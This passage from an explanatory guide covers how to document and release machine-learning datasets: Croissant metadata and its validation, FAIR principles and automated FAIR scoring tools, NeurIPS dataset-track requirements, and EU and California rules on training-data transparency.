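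Uploading is not always possible. The recorded set's volunteers may not have agreed to let their videos go to an outside company before the team has settled the conditions. Croissant Baker runs on the team's own computer with a command such as:

```
croissant-baker --input ./recorded-set \
  --name "Hand grips of 40 people" \
  --license "CC-BY-NC-4.0" \
  --creator "Grip Laboratory" \
  --output recorded-set.jsonld
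```

The tool finds the files, calculates a SHA-256 checksum for each, works out the columns and their types, and checks the result before saving it. The team has to supply everything else, such as the licence and the limitations. In the researchers' tests, no dataset took longer than 33 seconds, and the largest, almost 10 gigabytes of hospital records, took 13. They estimate that writing a description by hand takes 15 to 30 minutes.

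The tool would probably skip the clips in the recorded set, because it reads tables, images and several medical formats but the researchers list no support for video. It also doesn't detect links between tables, so someone would have to connect the clips to their labels by hand. It infers types from the values it finds, so it can get them wrong. In a test on the invented records of ten patients, it classified a decimal field as whole numbers because every value happened to be whole.

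The team could add the missing parts with mlcroissant, MLCommons' Python software for creating, checking and loading descriptions. People who don't program can use the Croissant Editor, a website with forms for the main fields and the RAI extension. The editor suggests a structure based on the files a user uploads. Akhtar and colleagues described it in 2024 as still at an early stage.

### What a validator can and cannot detect

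Copying a sample from the specification is another way to start, but several contain mistakes. The opening sample lacks a comma before "references", so it isn't valid JSON. Its context doesn't define the abbreviations "sc" and "cr" that it uses. Its checksums are labelled SHA-256 but have 32 digits, the length of an older type called MD5, so a program that checks them will reject even a perfect download. The specification gives the checksum of one archive twice, once with 64 digits and once with 40. The standard context in the appendix ends with a stray comma, which strict JSON doesn't allow.

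A validator, a program that checks a description against the rules, finds mistakes like the missing comma at once. It can also compare the description with the files. The *Croissant Baker* researchers deliberately removed a file, renamed part of a heart recording and changed the name of a column, and mlcroissant detected all three. This makes validation useful each time a team prepares a release. But some errors leave nothing for a program to find:

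| Error in the recorded set | Can a program detect it? |
|---|---|
| The description has no licence | Yes, because the field is required |
| The label table no longer has the column "final" | Yes, if the program opens the table |
| Someone edited the label table after release | Yes, if the description has a checksum |
| The columns for the two annotators are swapped | No, because both contain valid labels |
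| The description gives clock offsets in milliseconds, but the table has them in seconds | No, because both are numbers |
| The licence allows commercial use, but the consent form does not | No, because the consent form is not in the file |
| A third of the labels are wrong | No, because "gripping" is a valid label for any clip |

Software can also introduce false statements. Croissant Baker accepts a settings file in which the maker of a dataset can state whether it contains synthetic data. According to MIT-LCP, an earlier release read the word "false" in quotation marks as "true", so the dataset was described as containing synthetic data when its maker had stated the opposite. A validator could not have detected this error, because "true" is an acceptable value. The same release dropped other entries without warning, such as a source dataset without an address. The current release stops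 with an error message in these cases.

Kaggle generates Croissant descriptions automatically, so the stroke and diabetes tables that Gibson and colleagues examined there probably have them too. Such a description could list every column correctly without showing whether the data came from real patients.

### Can people fill it in consistently?

Akhtar and colleagues tested Croissant in April 2024 with nine volunteers from the community that develops it. The volunteers described ten popular datasets of text, images and sound, including COCO. Three volunteers independently described each dataset by filling in ten fields from the core format and six from the RAI extension. After each of the 30 descriptions, the volunteer answered questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

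The volunteers thought that Croissant captured the important information about the dataset in 25 of the 30 descriptions. They found the field names intuitive for about 83% of the descriptions and the specification understandable for about 90%. In seven cases, they thought that some fields were redundant or impossible to fill in, usually because the dataset's documentation had little information about matters such as who the annotators were.

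These ratings are weak evidence that newcomers would find Croissant easy. The volunteers already knew the project, and one produced six of the 30 descriptions, so there were far fewer than 30 independent opinions. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias and call for a study with people who don't know the format.

The study also used BLEU to measure how closely the three volunteers' entries matched. BLEU scores two texts from 0 to 1 based on the short runs of words they share. The average was 0.55 for the core fields and 0.41 for the RAI fields. The licence had the highest average (0.74) and the publisher the lowest (0.26). Publication dates scored only 0.31, even though a date leaves little room for different wording, so the volunteers may have disagreed about which date counts as publication. Akhtar and colleagues call BLEU noisy because two people can describe the same collection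 process correctly in different words and score close to zero.

*CroissantMiner* avoids that problem because its 22 raters only had to decide whether each machine-written entry was correct. They agreed almost perfectly on whether a dataset was live (a Gwet's AC of 0.96), but much less on the descriptions of preprocessing (0.46) and of how individual labels became final ones (0.45). The fields that describe quality are therefore among those that people interpret least consistently, so differences between two datasets' RAI entries may come from their writers' different ideas of what each field is for.

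### How completely repositories fill it in

At a week-long event for biologists and programmers in Barcelona in November 2024, Bolleman, Castro and colleagues combined Croissant descriptions from Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML in one searchable database. In *Assessment of metadata descriptors of AI-ready datasets*, they report that the platforms used the format inconsistently and that some required fields were missing. They call the results preliminary and give no percentages, and the format was only eight months old at the time. The more recent comparison with Croissant Baker suggests that gaps remained in 2026.

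Part of the cause is that the makers of datasets often leave out information that a platform would need to export. The average paper about a dataset contained the information for 19 of the 30 fields that *CroissantMiner* examined. More than 90% of the 602 papers discussed uses and limitations, but fewer than a quarter described missing data. Papers on datasets for robotics, the area closest to the recorded set, contained the least information, enough for about 18 fields.

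Croissant itself has spread quickly. In 2024, Akhtar and colleagues counted over 400,000 datasets with Croissant descriptions on the three main platforms. MLCommons gives a total of 700,000 for early 2026, while the Open Data Institute reports more than 800,000 on Hugging Face alone. These figures are hard to reconcile, and neither organisation explains its method. Google's search engine for datasets lets users filter for those with Croissant descriptions, and the machine-learning tools TensorFlow and PyTorch can load these datasets. Common Crawl, which publishes a very large archive of web pages, has adopted version 1.1 with its provenance terms. Neither MLCommons nor the Open Data Institute reports how many of these descriptions contain any RAI fields.

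## Publishing data by the FAIR principles and scoring the result

People outside a laboratory can't use a Croissant file that stays on the laboratory's computer. They need to be able to find the dataset it describes, obtain it, combine it with their own data and know what they may do with it. The fifteen FAIR principles cover these four needs, and a team can work through the principles step by step before release.

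### The fifteen principles as steps

The first decision is where to deposit the data. Suppose the team behind the recorded set chooses a repository that runs on Dataverse. Wilkinson and colleagues cite Dataverse as an example of FAIR practice because it issues a lasting identifier for every dataset and always publishes the metadata, even when access to the files is restricted.

| | Principle | Step for the recorded set |
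|---|---|---|
| F1 | Data and metadata have a globally unique and persistent identifier | Get a DOI (digital object identifier) from the repository |
| F2 | Rich metadata describe the data | Enter the sensors, the dates, the number of people and the labels, not just a title |
| F3 | The metadata include the identifier of the data | Put the DOI in the Croissant file and the datasheet |
| F4 | A searchable resource lists the data and metadata | Check that the set appears in a search engine for datasets |
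| A1 | People and programs can use the identifier to retrieve data and metadata over a standard protocol | Use HTTPS, the ordinary protocol of the web |
| A1.1 | The protocol is open, free and available to everyone | HTTPS qualifies, but a download program that only the laboratory has would not |
| A1.2 | The protocol allows for logins and permissions where necessary | Give approved users a token for the videos |
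| A2 | The metadata stay accessible after the data have gone | Choose a repository that keeps the page of a withdrawn dataset |
| I1 | Data and metadata use a formal, shared and widely applicable language | Publish the Croissant file, which uses JSON-LD |
| I2 | They use vocabularies that are themselves FAIR | Identify the objects people held by their Wikidata codes |
| I3 | They include qualified references to other data and metadata | State that the clips come from the full recordings, not just that the two are related |
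| R1 | Many accurate and relevant attributes describe the data | Publish the datasheet |
| R1.1 | Data and metadata have a clear and accessible licence | Name the non-commercial licence, after checking it against the consent forms |
| R1.2 | They have detailed provenance | Describe recruitment, recording, synchronisation and labelling |
| R1.3 | They meet the standards of the relevant field | Use file formats that other researchers on hand movement use |

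F1 requires a unique identifier that keeps working, such as a DOI. A web address is unique, but it stops working when someone reorganises the website. A DOI keeps leading to the dataset's page because the repository updates the link behind it. Each version needs its own DOI. If the team corrects 12 labels and releases version 2.0.0, a paper that cites the first DOI should still lead to the labels its authors used. *From Raw Hospital Records to an AI-Ready Surveillance Dataset* (Han, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of infections caught in a Chinese hospital, in which every release has its own DOI and one further DOI always leads to the newest.

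A2 matters when data have to be removed. If the university orders the team to take down the videos, the page should remain so that someone who follows an old citation can learn what the data were.

R1.3 may take the most effort, because the principles do not specify a standard. The life sciences alone had more than 600 standards when Wilkinson and colleagues wrote. Some communities therefore publish a FAIR Implementation Profile, which lists the solutions they have chosen for each principle. Valdestilhas, Windhouwer and colleagues discuss two of these profiles in *Comparing FAIR Assessment Tools and their Alignment with FAIR Implementation Profiles*, one for language data and one for a portal to Dutch social-science data. The second profile lists Croissant among its metadata formats.

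Wilkinson and colleagues say that a team can adopt the fifteen principles in any combination and add more over time.

### Why FAIR does not mean open

Principle A1.2 explicitly allows for logins and permissions, so data can be "accessible" without being open to everyone. Wilkinson and colleagues can therefore rate sensitive personal data as highly FAIR even if only its description and access rules are public.

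The videos in the recorded set may show volunteers' faces, so the team could release the sensor readings and labels to everyone but give the videos only to researchers who sign an agreement. The datasheet, the Croissant file and the rules for requesting access would be public.

Restricting access to a dataset need not lower its FAIR score much. MIMIC-IV is a large collection of American hospital records, and users need approval and a signed agreement to download its emergency-department module. Van Damme, Löbe and colleagues (2024) still gave the module 29 of 31 points for accessibility in *Assessing the use of HL7 FHIR for implementing the FAIR guiding principles*.

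Open data can also be far from FAIR. If the person who collected the scraped set put a download link on a personal web page, anyone could get the clips immediately, but the clips would have no persistent identifier, licence or account of their origin.

### Scoring by hand and by program

The principles are too general to score directly, since an evaluator must first decide, for example, what counts as "rich metadata". The Research Data Alliance (RDA), an international organisation for data sharing, therefore broke them down into 41 indicators. F1 became four indicators because an evaluator checks the data's identifier and the metadata's identifier separately, each for uniqueness and for persistence. The RDA ranks 20 indicators as essential, 14 as important and 7 as useful.

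Evaluators decide how to turn the answers into a score. Van Damme and colleagues gave 3 points for each essential indicator, 2 for each important one and 1 for each useful one, for a maximum of 95. In *FAIR EVA*, Aguilar Gómez and Bernal (2023) use weights of 2, 1.5 and 1 in their scoring tool. They note that the RDA meant its indicators to be descriptive rather than prescriptive, so people can implement them in different ways.

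Scoring by hand takes too long for a repository with thousands of datasets. Devaraju and Huber (2021), in *An automated solution for measuring the progress toward FAIR research data*, present F-UJI, a free program that needs only a dataset's DOI or web address. It collects the metadata it can find there and runs tests based on 17 metrics. For F1, it checks whether the identifier belongs to a recognised persistent type and leads to a page about the dataset. For F2, it treats metadata as "rich" if eight items are present: creator, title, publisher, publication date, summary, keywords, identifier and type of resource. For R1.1, it looks for a standard licence in a form that software can recognise.

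F-UJI skips A2, which requires metadata to stay available after the data are gone, because a program can't check this while the data still exist. Devaraju and Huber think A2 should be assessed for the repository rather than the dataset. F-UJI tests the remaining 16 metrics.

F-UJI's points also change between versions and configurations. The maximum was 22 in one of the studies below, 24 in another and 26 in a third, so a score of 20 means little without the maximum.

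### One score worked through

Han and colleagues' dataset contains 1,240 infections from 39 months at a district hospital with 1,100 beds. They turned monthly Chinese spreadsheets into English tables with 57 variables per infection, and deposited them in Zenodo, a general repository, with a DOI, a code book and an open licence. They then scored the result in two ways:

| | F-UJI | By hand |
|---|---|---|
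| Findable | 6 of 7 | 4 of 4 |
| Accessible | 6 of 7 | 3 of 3 |
| Interoperable | 4 of 6 | 2.5 of 3 |
| Reusable | 5 of 6 | 4.5 of 5 |
| Total | 21 of 26 (81%) | 14 of 15 (93%) |

F-UJI rated the dataset "moderate" and marked only one metric as completely unmet, the use of vocabularies that software can interpret. Han and colleagues also marked the dataset down on this point in their manual scoring. They gave themselves half a mark for I1 because they had linked their terms for infection sites to an American standard but had not fully coded the data in the large medical vocabularies.

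The other half mark was for R1.3, because Zenodo guarantees storage for ten years but not indefinitely. The reservation is sensible, but R1.3 is about a field's standards, not storage. The checklist also leaves out A1.2, on logins, and adds an "R1.4", on certified repositories, which is not one of the fifteen published principles. Han and colleagues describe the checklist's 15 items as the core indicators that apply to their data, while the RDA's full list has 41.

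Two of the dataset's own authors scored it manually. They worked independently, then resolved their disagreements and published their reasons for each mark. Those reasons are more useful than the 93% because an outsider can check them.

### Two raters, two packages

Van Damme and Löbe each independently scored two versions of the MIMIC-IV emergency module against all 41 indicators. The original consists of ordinary tables on a repository's website, and the other version is a conversion to FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health records.

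The two raters disagreed on 10 indicators for the original (kappa 0.51, moderate agreement on the scale they used) and on 9 for the FHIR version (kappa 0.38, fair agreement). The FHIR version has the lower kappa despite one fewer disagreement because both raters passed most of its indicators, which is another example of the kappa paradox. Discussion settled 7 of the 19 disagreements, and a third expert decided the other 12.

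The final score was 60 of 95 points (63%) for the original and 82 (86%) for the FHIR version. The paper also lists each rater's first answers, and adding them up with the same weights gives a less tidy result:

| | Original | FHIR version |
|---|---|---|
| Van Damme's first answers | 73 (77%) | 69 (73%) |
| Löbe's first answers | 56 (59%) | 87 (92%) |
| Final answers | 60 (63%) | 82 (86%) |

The conversion made the data slightly less FAIR according to van Damme's answers, but much more FAIR according to Löbe's. Both specialize in medical data, know the FAIR principles and worked from the same written guidelines. A difference of ten or fifteen points between two datasets scored by different people could therefore be due entirely to differences between the scorers.

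The choice of weights mattered much less. With FAIR EVA's weights, the final answers would give 61% and 86%.

The score rose from 63% to 86% mainly because the conversion put the records into a shared medical format with descriptions that software can read, which raised interoperability from 5 points to the full 19. It did not make any diagnosis or blood-pressure reading more accurate. The FHIR version also lost its licence information and the persistent identifier for its data. Those losses lowered the score by 8 points, but gains of 30 points elsewhere outweighed them. Someone who needs to know whether a use is legal should check the result for R1.1, the licence criterion, whatever the total is.

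### Programs that disagree

A program gives the same answer each time it runs the same test on the same metadata, but different programs run different tests. Sun, Emonet and Dumontier (2022), in *A comprehensive comparison of automated FAIRness Evaluation Tools*, put three public datasets through F-UJI and another tool, the FAIR Evaluator:

| Dataset | F-UJI | FAIR Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| GeoData, from an earth-science repository | 16 of 16 | 17 of 22 |
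| CORD-19, a collection of papers on Kaggle | 12 of 16 | 13 of 22 |
| NL-Covid-19, from a Dutch public health institute | 11 of 16 | 13 of 22 |

Some of the difference comes from scope, since four of the five tests that GeoData failed in the FAIR Evaluator had no counterpart in F-UJI. The fifth test, for a persistent data identifier, had conflicting results because the tools interpreted the DOI in different but reasonable ways. F-UJI treated the DOI as the identifier of the data, so the data had a persistent identifier. The FAIR Evaluator treated the DOI as the identifier of the metadata and the download link, which is not persistent, as the identifier of the data.

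The tools also gave different results for CORD-19's licence, which its metadata listed as "Other (specified in description)". F-UJI accepted this as licence information, while the FAIR Evaluator required a link to an actual licence. Both tools reported no valid licence for the Dutch dataset, although its metadata contained one. The FAIR Evaluator rejected the first of two licence statements, the Dutch for "no restrictions", and stopped before reaching the valid one. A user who relied on either tool might have passed over data that were free to use.

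Three datasets is a small sample, and developers have since revised the tools. But Lu, Wein and Werth (2026), in *Measuring FAIR Data Compliance in German Energy Research*, found the same kind of gap in a random sample of 384 energy datasets. After rescaling, F-UJI's scores were on average 24% higher than FAIR-Checker's for interoperability and 48% higher for reusability. When Lu and colleagues compared the tools' maturity levels instead, F-UJI's reusability ratings were 4% lower than FAIR-Checker's. They suggest that F-UJI benefits from the metadata that repositories keep with a DOI, while FAIR-Checker applies stricter tests to the dataset's web page.

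*Comparing FAIR Assessment Tools* cites a review of 20 tools with a total of 1,180 metrics, some of which were unrelated to FAIR. A European task force found that different tools could give the same dataset widely different results. According to its report, *FAIR Assessment Tools*, developers differ in how they interpret the metrics, the ways of publishing metadata and even the purpose of FAIR. The task force brought developers together to agree on how a repository should present its metadata, so that every tool would at least start from the same information.

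Institutions that use the scores are cautious about them. Helmholtz, a German research organisation, runs F-UJI on its datasets but recommends interpreting the results carefully. The European Open Science Cloud, a shared system for research data, sets no minimum score because it considers practice too different between fields.

### How much of the score belongs to the repository

In *COVID-19-related research data availability and quality according to the FAIR principles*, Sofi-Mahmudi, Raittio and colleagues (2024) ran F-UJI on 5,700 deposits of data from COVID-19 papers. The average score was 9.4 out of 22. Deposits in Harvard Dataverse averaged 15.8, and those on GitHub, a site for sharing program code, averaged 4.5. The type of article made little difference to the score. A statistical model based on the repository, along with citations and the journal's standing, explained 81% of the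 variation in scores.

The GitHub scores hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.13 across 2,152 deposits, so teams there got almost the same score however much documentation they wrote. F-UJI looks for metadata in standard places that GitHub does not fill. In Harvard Dataverse the standard deviation was 3.65, which leaves more room for a team's own choices to affect the score.

This is useful advice for the recorded set's team, because a good repository meets many of the FAIR criteria for them. It also gives people comparing datasets a reason for caution, since moving the scraped set from GitHub to a Dataverse repository would probably raise its score by several points without anyone learning more about the clips.

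### Do FAIR scores track the quality of the data?

*FAIRness and data quality assessment of urban air quality monitoring datasets* tested four public datasets with F-UJI and also examined the files themselves for faults such as missing values and inconsistent formats.

| Provider | F-UJI metrics passed, of 16 | State of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency | 1 | Errors remained after repeated cleaning |
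| US Environmental Protection Agency | 6 | More consistent and accurate, better structured |
| German Environment Agency | 7 | Errors remained after repeated cleaning |
| World Health Organization | 8 | More consistent and accurate, better structured |

The study reports a correlation between quality problems and low FAIR scores, but gives no coefficient. The German data passed one more metric than the American data, although they were in clearly worse condition. When each of the two better datasets is compared with each of the two worse ones, the better one scores higher in three of the four pairs, which could easily happen by chance.

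Some link between FAIR scores and quality was also likely from the start, because the quality criteria included traceability and ease of access, which overlap with FAIR. The FAIR scores were also doubtful, because F-UJI treated the links to the data as ordinary web pages, and the researchers had to check several results by hand. The study is too small to rule out a real connection, but it does not support using a FAIR score as a substitute for opening the files.

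One fault was pollutant concentrations below zero, which neither the files nor the metadata explained. A negative concentration might come from a broken instrument or a processing error. A FAIR evaluation can penalise the missing explanation but does not test whether the values are possible.

None of the RDA's 41 indicators covers the number of examples, how well they represent a population, or whether the values are right. The word "accurate" appears only in R1, where it refers to the attributes that describe the data. The stroke table on Kaggle, which may not describe real patients, could still earn points for provenance. F-UJI's provenance test checks for items such as a creator and a creation date, so an uploader's name and the upload date might be enough.

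The hospital dataset has a fault that its scores do not reflect. It records each patient's age and also has a yes/no column for "age over 70", which is "yes" for 234 of the 1,240 infections, or 18.9%. But a quarter of the patients were 76 or older, so the true figure must be at least 25%. A similar column for "age over 60" is "yes" for 170. Even if no infection is marked "yes" in both columns, together they cover only a third of the infections, although the patient was 68 or older in half of all infections.

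The likely cause is that Han and colleagues' program derived these columns from a free-text field in which hospital staff listed risk factors. A "no" would then mean only that nobody wrote the factor down. The same may be true of chronic lung disease, which is "no" for every patient, although 505 of the infections were in the lower respiratory tract. The paper reports that these columns have no missing values and gives the dataset full marks for R1. Users can correct the age columns from the exact ages, but they cannot recover an unrecorded lung disease.

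The score also doesn't measure privacy. Han and colleagues report that every combination of age decade, sex, ward and month in the public data covers at least seven infections. With about 32 infections a month across 38 wards, the patients in an average month would have to fall into at most four such groups, which is hard to believe. Anyone publishing similar records should repeat the calculation before relying on the method.

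*Automatic transparency evaluation for open knowledge extraction systems* (Basereh, Caputo and Brennan, 2023) combined three FAIR tools with a separate data quality tool to judge three databases that different programs had built from the same papers.

### What FAIR² and CARE add

The original FAIR principles leave the choice of technology open, while FAIR² ("FAIR squared") specifies many of the technologies to use. Gonzalez and Hill (2025), in *From FAIR to FAIR²*, list these standards for it: JSON-LD for the description, SHACL for rules that a program can check the description against, QUDT for units of measurement, and PROV-O for provenance. Croissant and Croissant RAI provide the machine learning part.

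The FAIR² specification's most practical addition is a compulsory dictionary of variables, which must give each variable a definition, a data type, a unit from the QUDT list and a link to the activity that produced it. For the recorded set's table of clock offsets, the team would have to state that the column is in milliseconds, and software could then convert the values to other units.

FAIR² also has fields for ethical review, known biases and limitations. In its own sample, the bias entry reads "Dataset underrepresents minority groups", without naming the groups or giving any numbers. An automated check would count that field as complete, even though a user would learn almost nothing from it.

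FAIR² is a commercial product as well as a specification. *FAIR² Data Management* describes a service from the scientific publisher Frontiers that helps researchers prepare and publish datasets in this form. Frontiers therefore has an interest in persuading people that FAIR alone is not enough, although FAIR does have gaps.

The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) are about people's rights over data. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published them in 2019 for data about Indigenous peoples. According to the air-quality study, CARE emphasises governance and ethics, while FAIR covers data and metadata more broadly.

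One of the datasets in Valdestilhas and colleagues' comparison shows why someone might want to apply both FAIR and CARE. It comes from an archive of endangered languages and concerns Awetí, the language of an Indigenous people in Brazil. A FAIR tool can test whether a program can retrieve the recordings and read their licence. Under CARE, one would also ask whether the Awetí benefit from the archive and can decide who uses it, which they would have to answer themselves.

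## What conferences and laws require

The FAIR and CARE principles are voluntary unless a funder, publisher or government requires them. But conferences now require documentation before they accept a paper about a dataset, and laws require it of companies that train AI systems.

### How NeurIPS made Croissant compulsory

NeurIPS has had a separate track for dataset papers since 2021. In 2024 it encouraged authors to attach a Croissant file, but many found this a burden because the tools were still immature (Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues, 2025, *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks*). By 2025 the main platforms could generate the file, and the organisers made it compulsory to attach one. In 2026 they added a minimum set of responsible-AI fields.

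Authors of a dataset paper now have six steps to follow:

1. Host the dataset where it will remain available after the conference. NeurIPS prefers Harvard Dataverse, Kaggle, Hugging Face and OpenML.
2. Download the Croissant file that the platform generates, or write one if the data are elsewhere.
3. Add the responsible-AI fields, which none of the four platforms fills in.
4. Run the file through an online validator.
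5. Submit the file and the dataset's web address with the paper. The 2026 deadline was 6 May.
6. If the paper is accepted, make the dataset public by the deadline for the final version.

For step 2, the NeurIPS list of core fields differs slightly from the MLCommons list. It adds the record sets, which authors may omit if Croissant can't handle their file type, and leaves out the description, the creator and the publication date. The recorded set's team should fill in the fields on both lists. Because reviewers are not supposed to know who wrote a paper, the team has to anonymise the creator or, if it can't anonymise the data, request an exception.

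Reviewers must be able to open the data without asking the authors. For datasets larger than 4 gigabytes, NeurIPS also requires a small sample. At 5 megabits a second, the recorded set's 40 hours of video would take up about 90 gigabytes, so the team would need to provide a sample and explain how it chose the contents.

The team's plan to give the videos only to researchers who sign an agreement could break NeurIPS rules, which allow restricted access only if the public good requires it, as with sensitive medical data. The approval procedure must already exist, be open to a large section of the public, work quickly and last for many years. NeurIPS explicitly rules out using a data transfer agreement to restrict access for other reasons. A laboratory that decides on each request by email would probably not meet these requirements. The team could instead use a repository with an established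 approval procedure or, if the consent forms allow it, blur the volunteers' faces and publish the videos openly.

### The eight responsible-AI fields

The table gives NeurIPS's minimum set, with possible entries for the recorded set.

| Field | What authors describe | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| "dataLimitations" | Gaps, quality problems and uses to avoid | "The volunteers were 19 to 34 years old and none reported a hand injury. Do not use the data to assess patients." |
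| "dataBiases" | Who or what is over- or under-represented | "37 of the 40 people are right-handed, and all answered one university's notice." |
| "personalSensitiveInformation" | Personal details in the data | "Ages, handedness, and videos that may show faces" |
| "dataUseCases" | What the data measure, and the uses for which there is evidence | "Recognising grips, tested on 10 people outside the training set. Not tested for grip strength." |
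| "dataSocialImpact" | Likely benefits and harms, and steps to reduce the harms | "May help designers of artificial hands. Employers could misuse it to monitor workers." |
| "hasSyntheticData" | Whether the data include artificially generated examples | "false" |
| "wasDerivedFrom" | The datasets from which this one comes | No earlier dataset to name |
| "wasGeneratedBy" | Collection, preprocessing and labelling, and who did them | "Recording, alignment by three claps, labelling by two annotators (kappa 0.70)" |

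The first five fields come from the published Croissant RAI vocabulary. "hasSyntheticData" is not among that vocabulary's 20 fields. The last two fields come from PROV-O, the provenance vocabulary.

Authors describe labelling under "wasGeneratedBy", with agreement scores "where available", and can leave all six Croissant RAI fields on labelling blank. A team that never measured agreement can therefore meet the requirement.

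The guidance in NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, a web form for adding the fields, is stricter about vague answers. Authors should give the actual distribution of people instead of writing that a dataset "may contain demographic bias". They should also list uses for which they have no evidence, even if those uses seem like natural extensions of the dataset's purpose.

The validator can't enforce this advice. It checks whether the file is valid JSON, follows the Croissant rules and includes the required RAI fields, and whether software can load records within a reasonable time. An entry such as "None known" under biases would presumably pass, so reviewers have to read the entries themselves. NeurIPS tells them to report empty or placeholder text.

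The possible sanctions depend on the fault:

| Fault | Possible consequence |
|---|---|
| Invalid Croissant file, or data that reviewers can't open | Rejection without review |
| Missing RAI fields | Reviewers see a warning, and the organisers may reject the paper |
| Placeholder text | Rejection without review |
| Restricted access without a good reason | Rejection without review |
| Changes after the deadline that invalidate the reviews | Removal from the conference or its proceedings |
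| An accepted dataset that is not public in time | Removal from the conference and its proceedings |

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

The track received 1,995 submissions in 2025, up from 1,820 the year before. NeurIPS reports that the metadata in the first submissions lacked a licence in 11.9% of cases, a description in 4.9%, a web address in 3.5% and a name in fewer than 1%. These percentages can't be converted into numbers of papers because NeurIPS doesn't state how many submissions included a dataset. Most accepted papers eventually had the required metadata.

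A missing licence is the most serious of these gaps, because without one others cannot be sure they may use the data. The platforms may have contributed to this gap, since Hugging Face and Kaggle left the licence field empty in the Croissant Baker tests.

NeurIPS reports that very few submissions included the responsible-AI fields, which were still optional, but gives no percentage. It concluded that authors needed clearer instructions and that platforms should help produce the entries.

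NeurIPS also surveyed reviewers, and 155 of the track's 2,680 answered. Of those, 11% (about 17 people) had judged the dataset from the paper alone. The true share may be higher, because reviewers who answer surveys may be more conscientious than the rest. A complete Croissant file therefore doesn't show that a reviewer has looked at the data.

NeurIPS reports that it checked 2026 submissions after the deadline and rejected those that clearly failed to provide a valid Croissant file, but it doesn't say how many. Authors learned the decisions on 24 September, but NeurIPS appears not to have published compliance figures for the round. It is too early to tell whether the new fields contain useful answers.

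### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Its data rules bind "providers", the companies and other bodies that develop an AI system or model and put it on the market. Publishing a dataset does not make a laboratory a provider, and the Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. The team behind the recorded set therefore has no duties under these rules, although data-protection law still applies to the videos.

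The rules become relevant when a company trains a product on the data. The recorded set's licence excludes commercial use, but suppose all 40 volunteers later agree to a wider licence, and a company uses the clips to train a program for a motorised glove that helps patients grip. The program is a high-risk system if it is a safety component and the glove needs assessment by an outside body as a medical device. A program that evaluates warehouse workers by how they handle parcels would also be high-risk, because the Act lists evaluating workers as a high-risk use.

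Under *Article 10*, the provider of a high-risk system has to manage its training, validation and test data in a way that suits the system's purpose. This includes:

- the design choices, and the assumptions about what the data measure
- how people collected the data, where the data came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection
- preparation, such as labelling and cleaning
- an assessment of whether the necessary data are available, sufficient in quantity and suitable
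- a search for biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination, and measures against them
- gaps in the data, and how to deal with them

The data must also be relevant to the system's purpose and "sufficiently representative", with as few errors and gaps as the provider can manage. Providers have to consider where and in what circumstances people will use the system, so a company selling the glove in Portugal would need to ask whether data from one university elsewhere are adequate.

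These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, postponed the start of Article 10 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as the evaluation of workers, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as the glove.

The main reasons were that technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. A company that follows an official EU standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others are still unfinished. Companies therefore have no official standard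 for judging whether data are "sufficiently representative".

Systems already on sale when the rules begin to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A glove that reaches the market in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale without meeting Article 10. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

One part of the 2026 amendment, the new Article 4a, already applies. It lets companies process sensitive personal data, such as health or ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct biases. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must also keep the sensitive data from other parties and delete them once they have corrected the bias. A company could therefore check whether the glove works less well for people with a particular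 illness, but Article 4a would not allow the recorded set's team to publish the volunteers' medical histories.

### The EU's summary of training content

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The summary must follow a template that the European Commission published in July 2025. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The duty also applies to open-source models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

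In the template, providers first identify the model and give the approximate amount of each type of training data, using very wide ranges. For text, the ranges are under 1 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and above 10 trillion. Providers then describe their sources, including public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. They also explain how they respected copyright holders' refusals and removed illegal content.

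Providers have to name only large public datasets, those that make up more than 3% of the public data of their type. For a video model trained on 10,000 hours of public video, the threshold would be 300 hours. The provider could therefore cover the recorded set, with its 40 hours, in a general description without naming it, however good its datasheet was.

Providers list the top 10% of domain names they scraped themselves, ranked by the amount of content taken. Small companies may list fewer. If the person who collected the scraped set trained such a model, compiling the list would depend on whether anyone had saved each clip's web address.

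### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text, images or video, so it would not affect the company that makes the glove. It would apply to a company that used the recorded set to improve how a video generator draws hands, if that company offered the generator to the public in California. The company would have to publish a summary of its training data on its website before releasing the system or a substantial update, which includes retraining that materially changes how the system works. The duty extends to systems released since 2022, including free ones.

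Popular AI's newsletter article *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) describes the twelve topics listed in California's law and the dispute about them. Developers must give the sources or owners of the datasets, the datasets' purpose in the system, the number of data points and the types of data. They must state whether they bought or licensed the data and whether the data include protected works, personal information or aggregate information about consumers. They must also cover processing, collection dates, the date of first use and synthetic data.

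Developers can cover the required topics with very general answers. OpenAI groups its data sources into broad categories, such as public material and data from partners, and states that it began collecting data around 2018. An illustrator can't learn from such a summary whether a company used a particular drawing.

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, has asked the courts to block the law. It argues that California is unconstitutionally compelling it to speak and to reveal trade secrets, and that the law is too vague. The state replies that the summaries are factual information about a product and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. A federal judge refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026 because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. The appeal court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November. That appeal concerns only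 a temporary block, so a decision would not settle whether the law is constitutional. Meanwhile, developers still have to comply.

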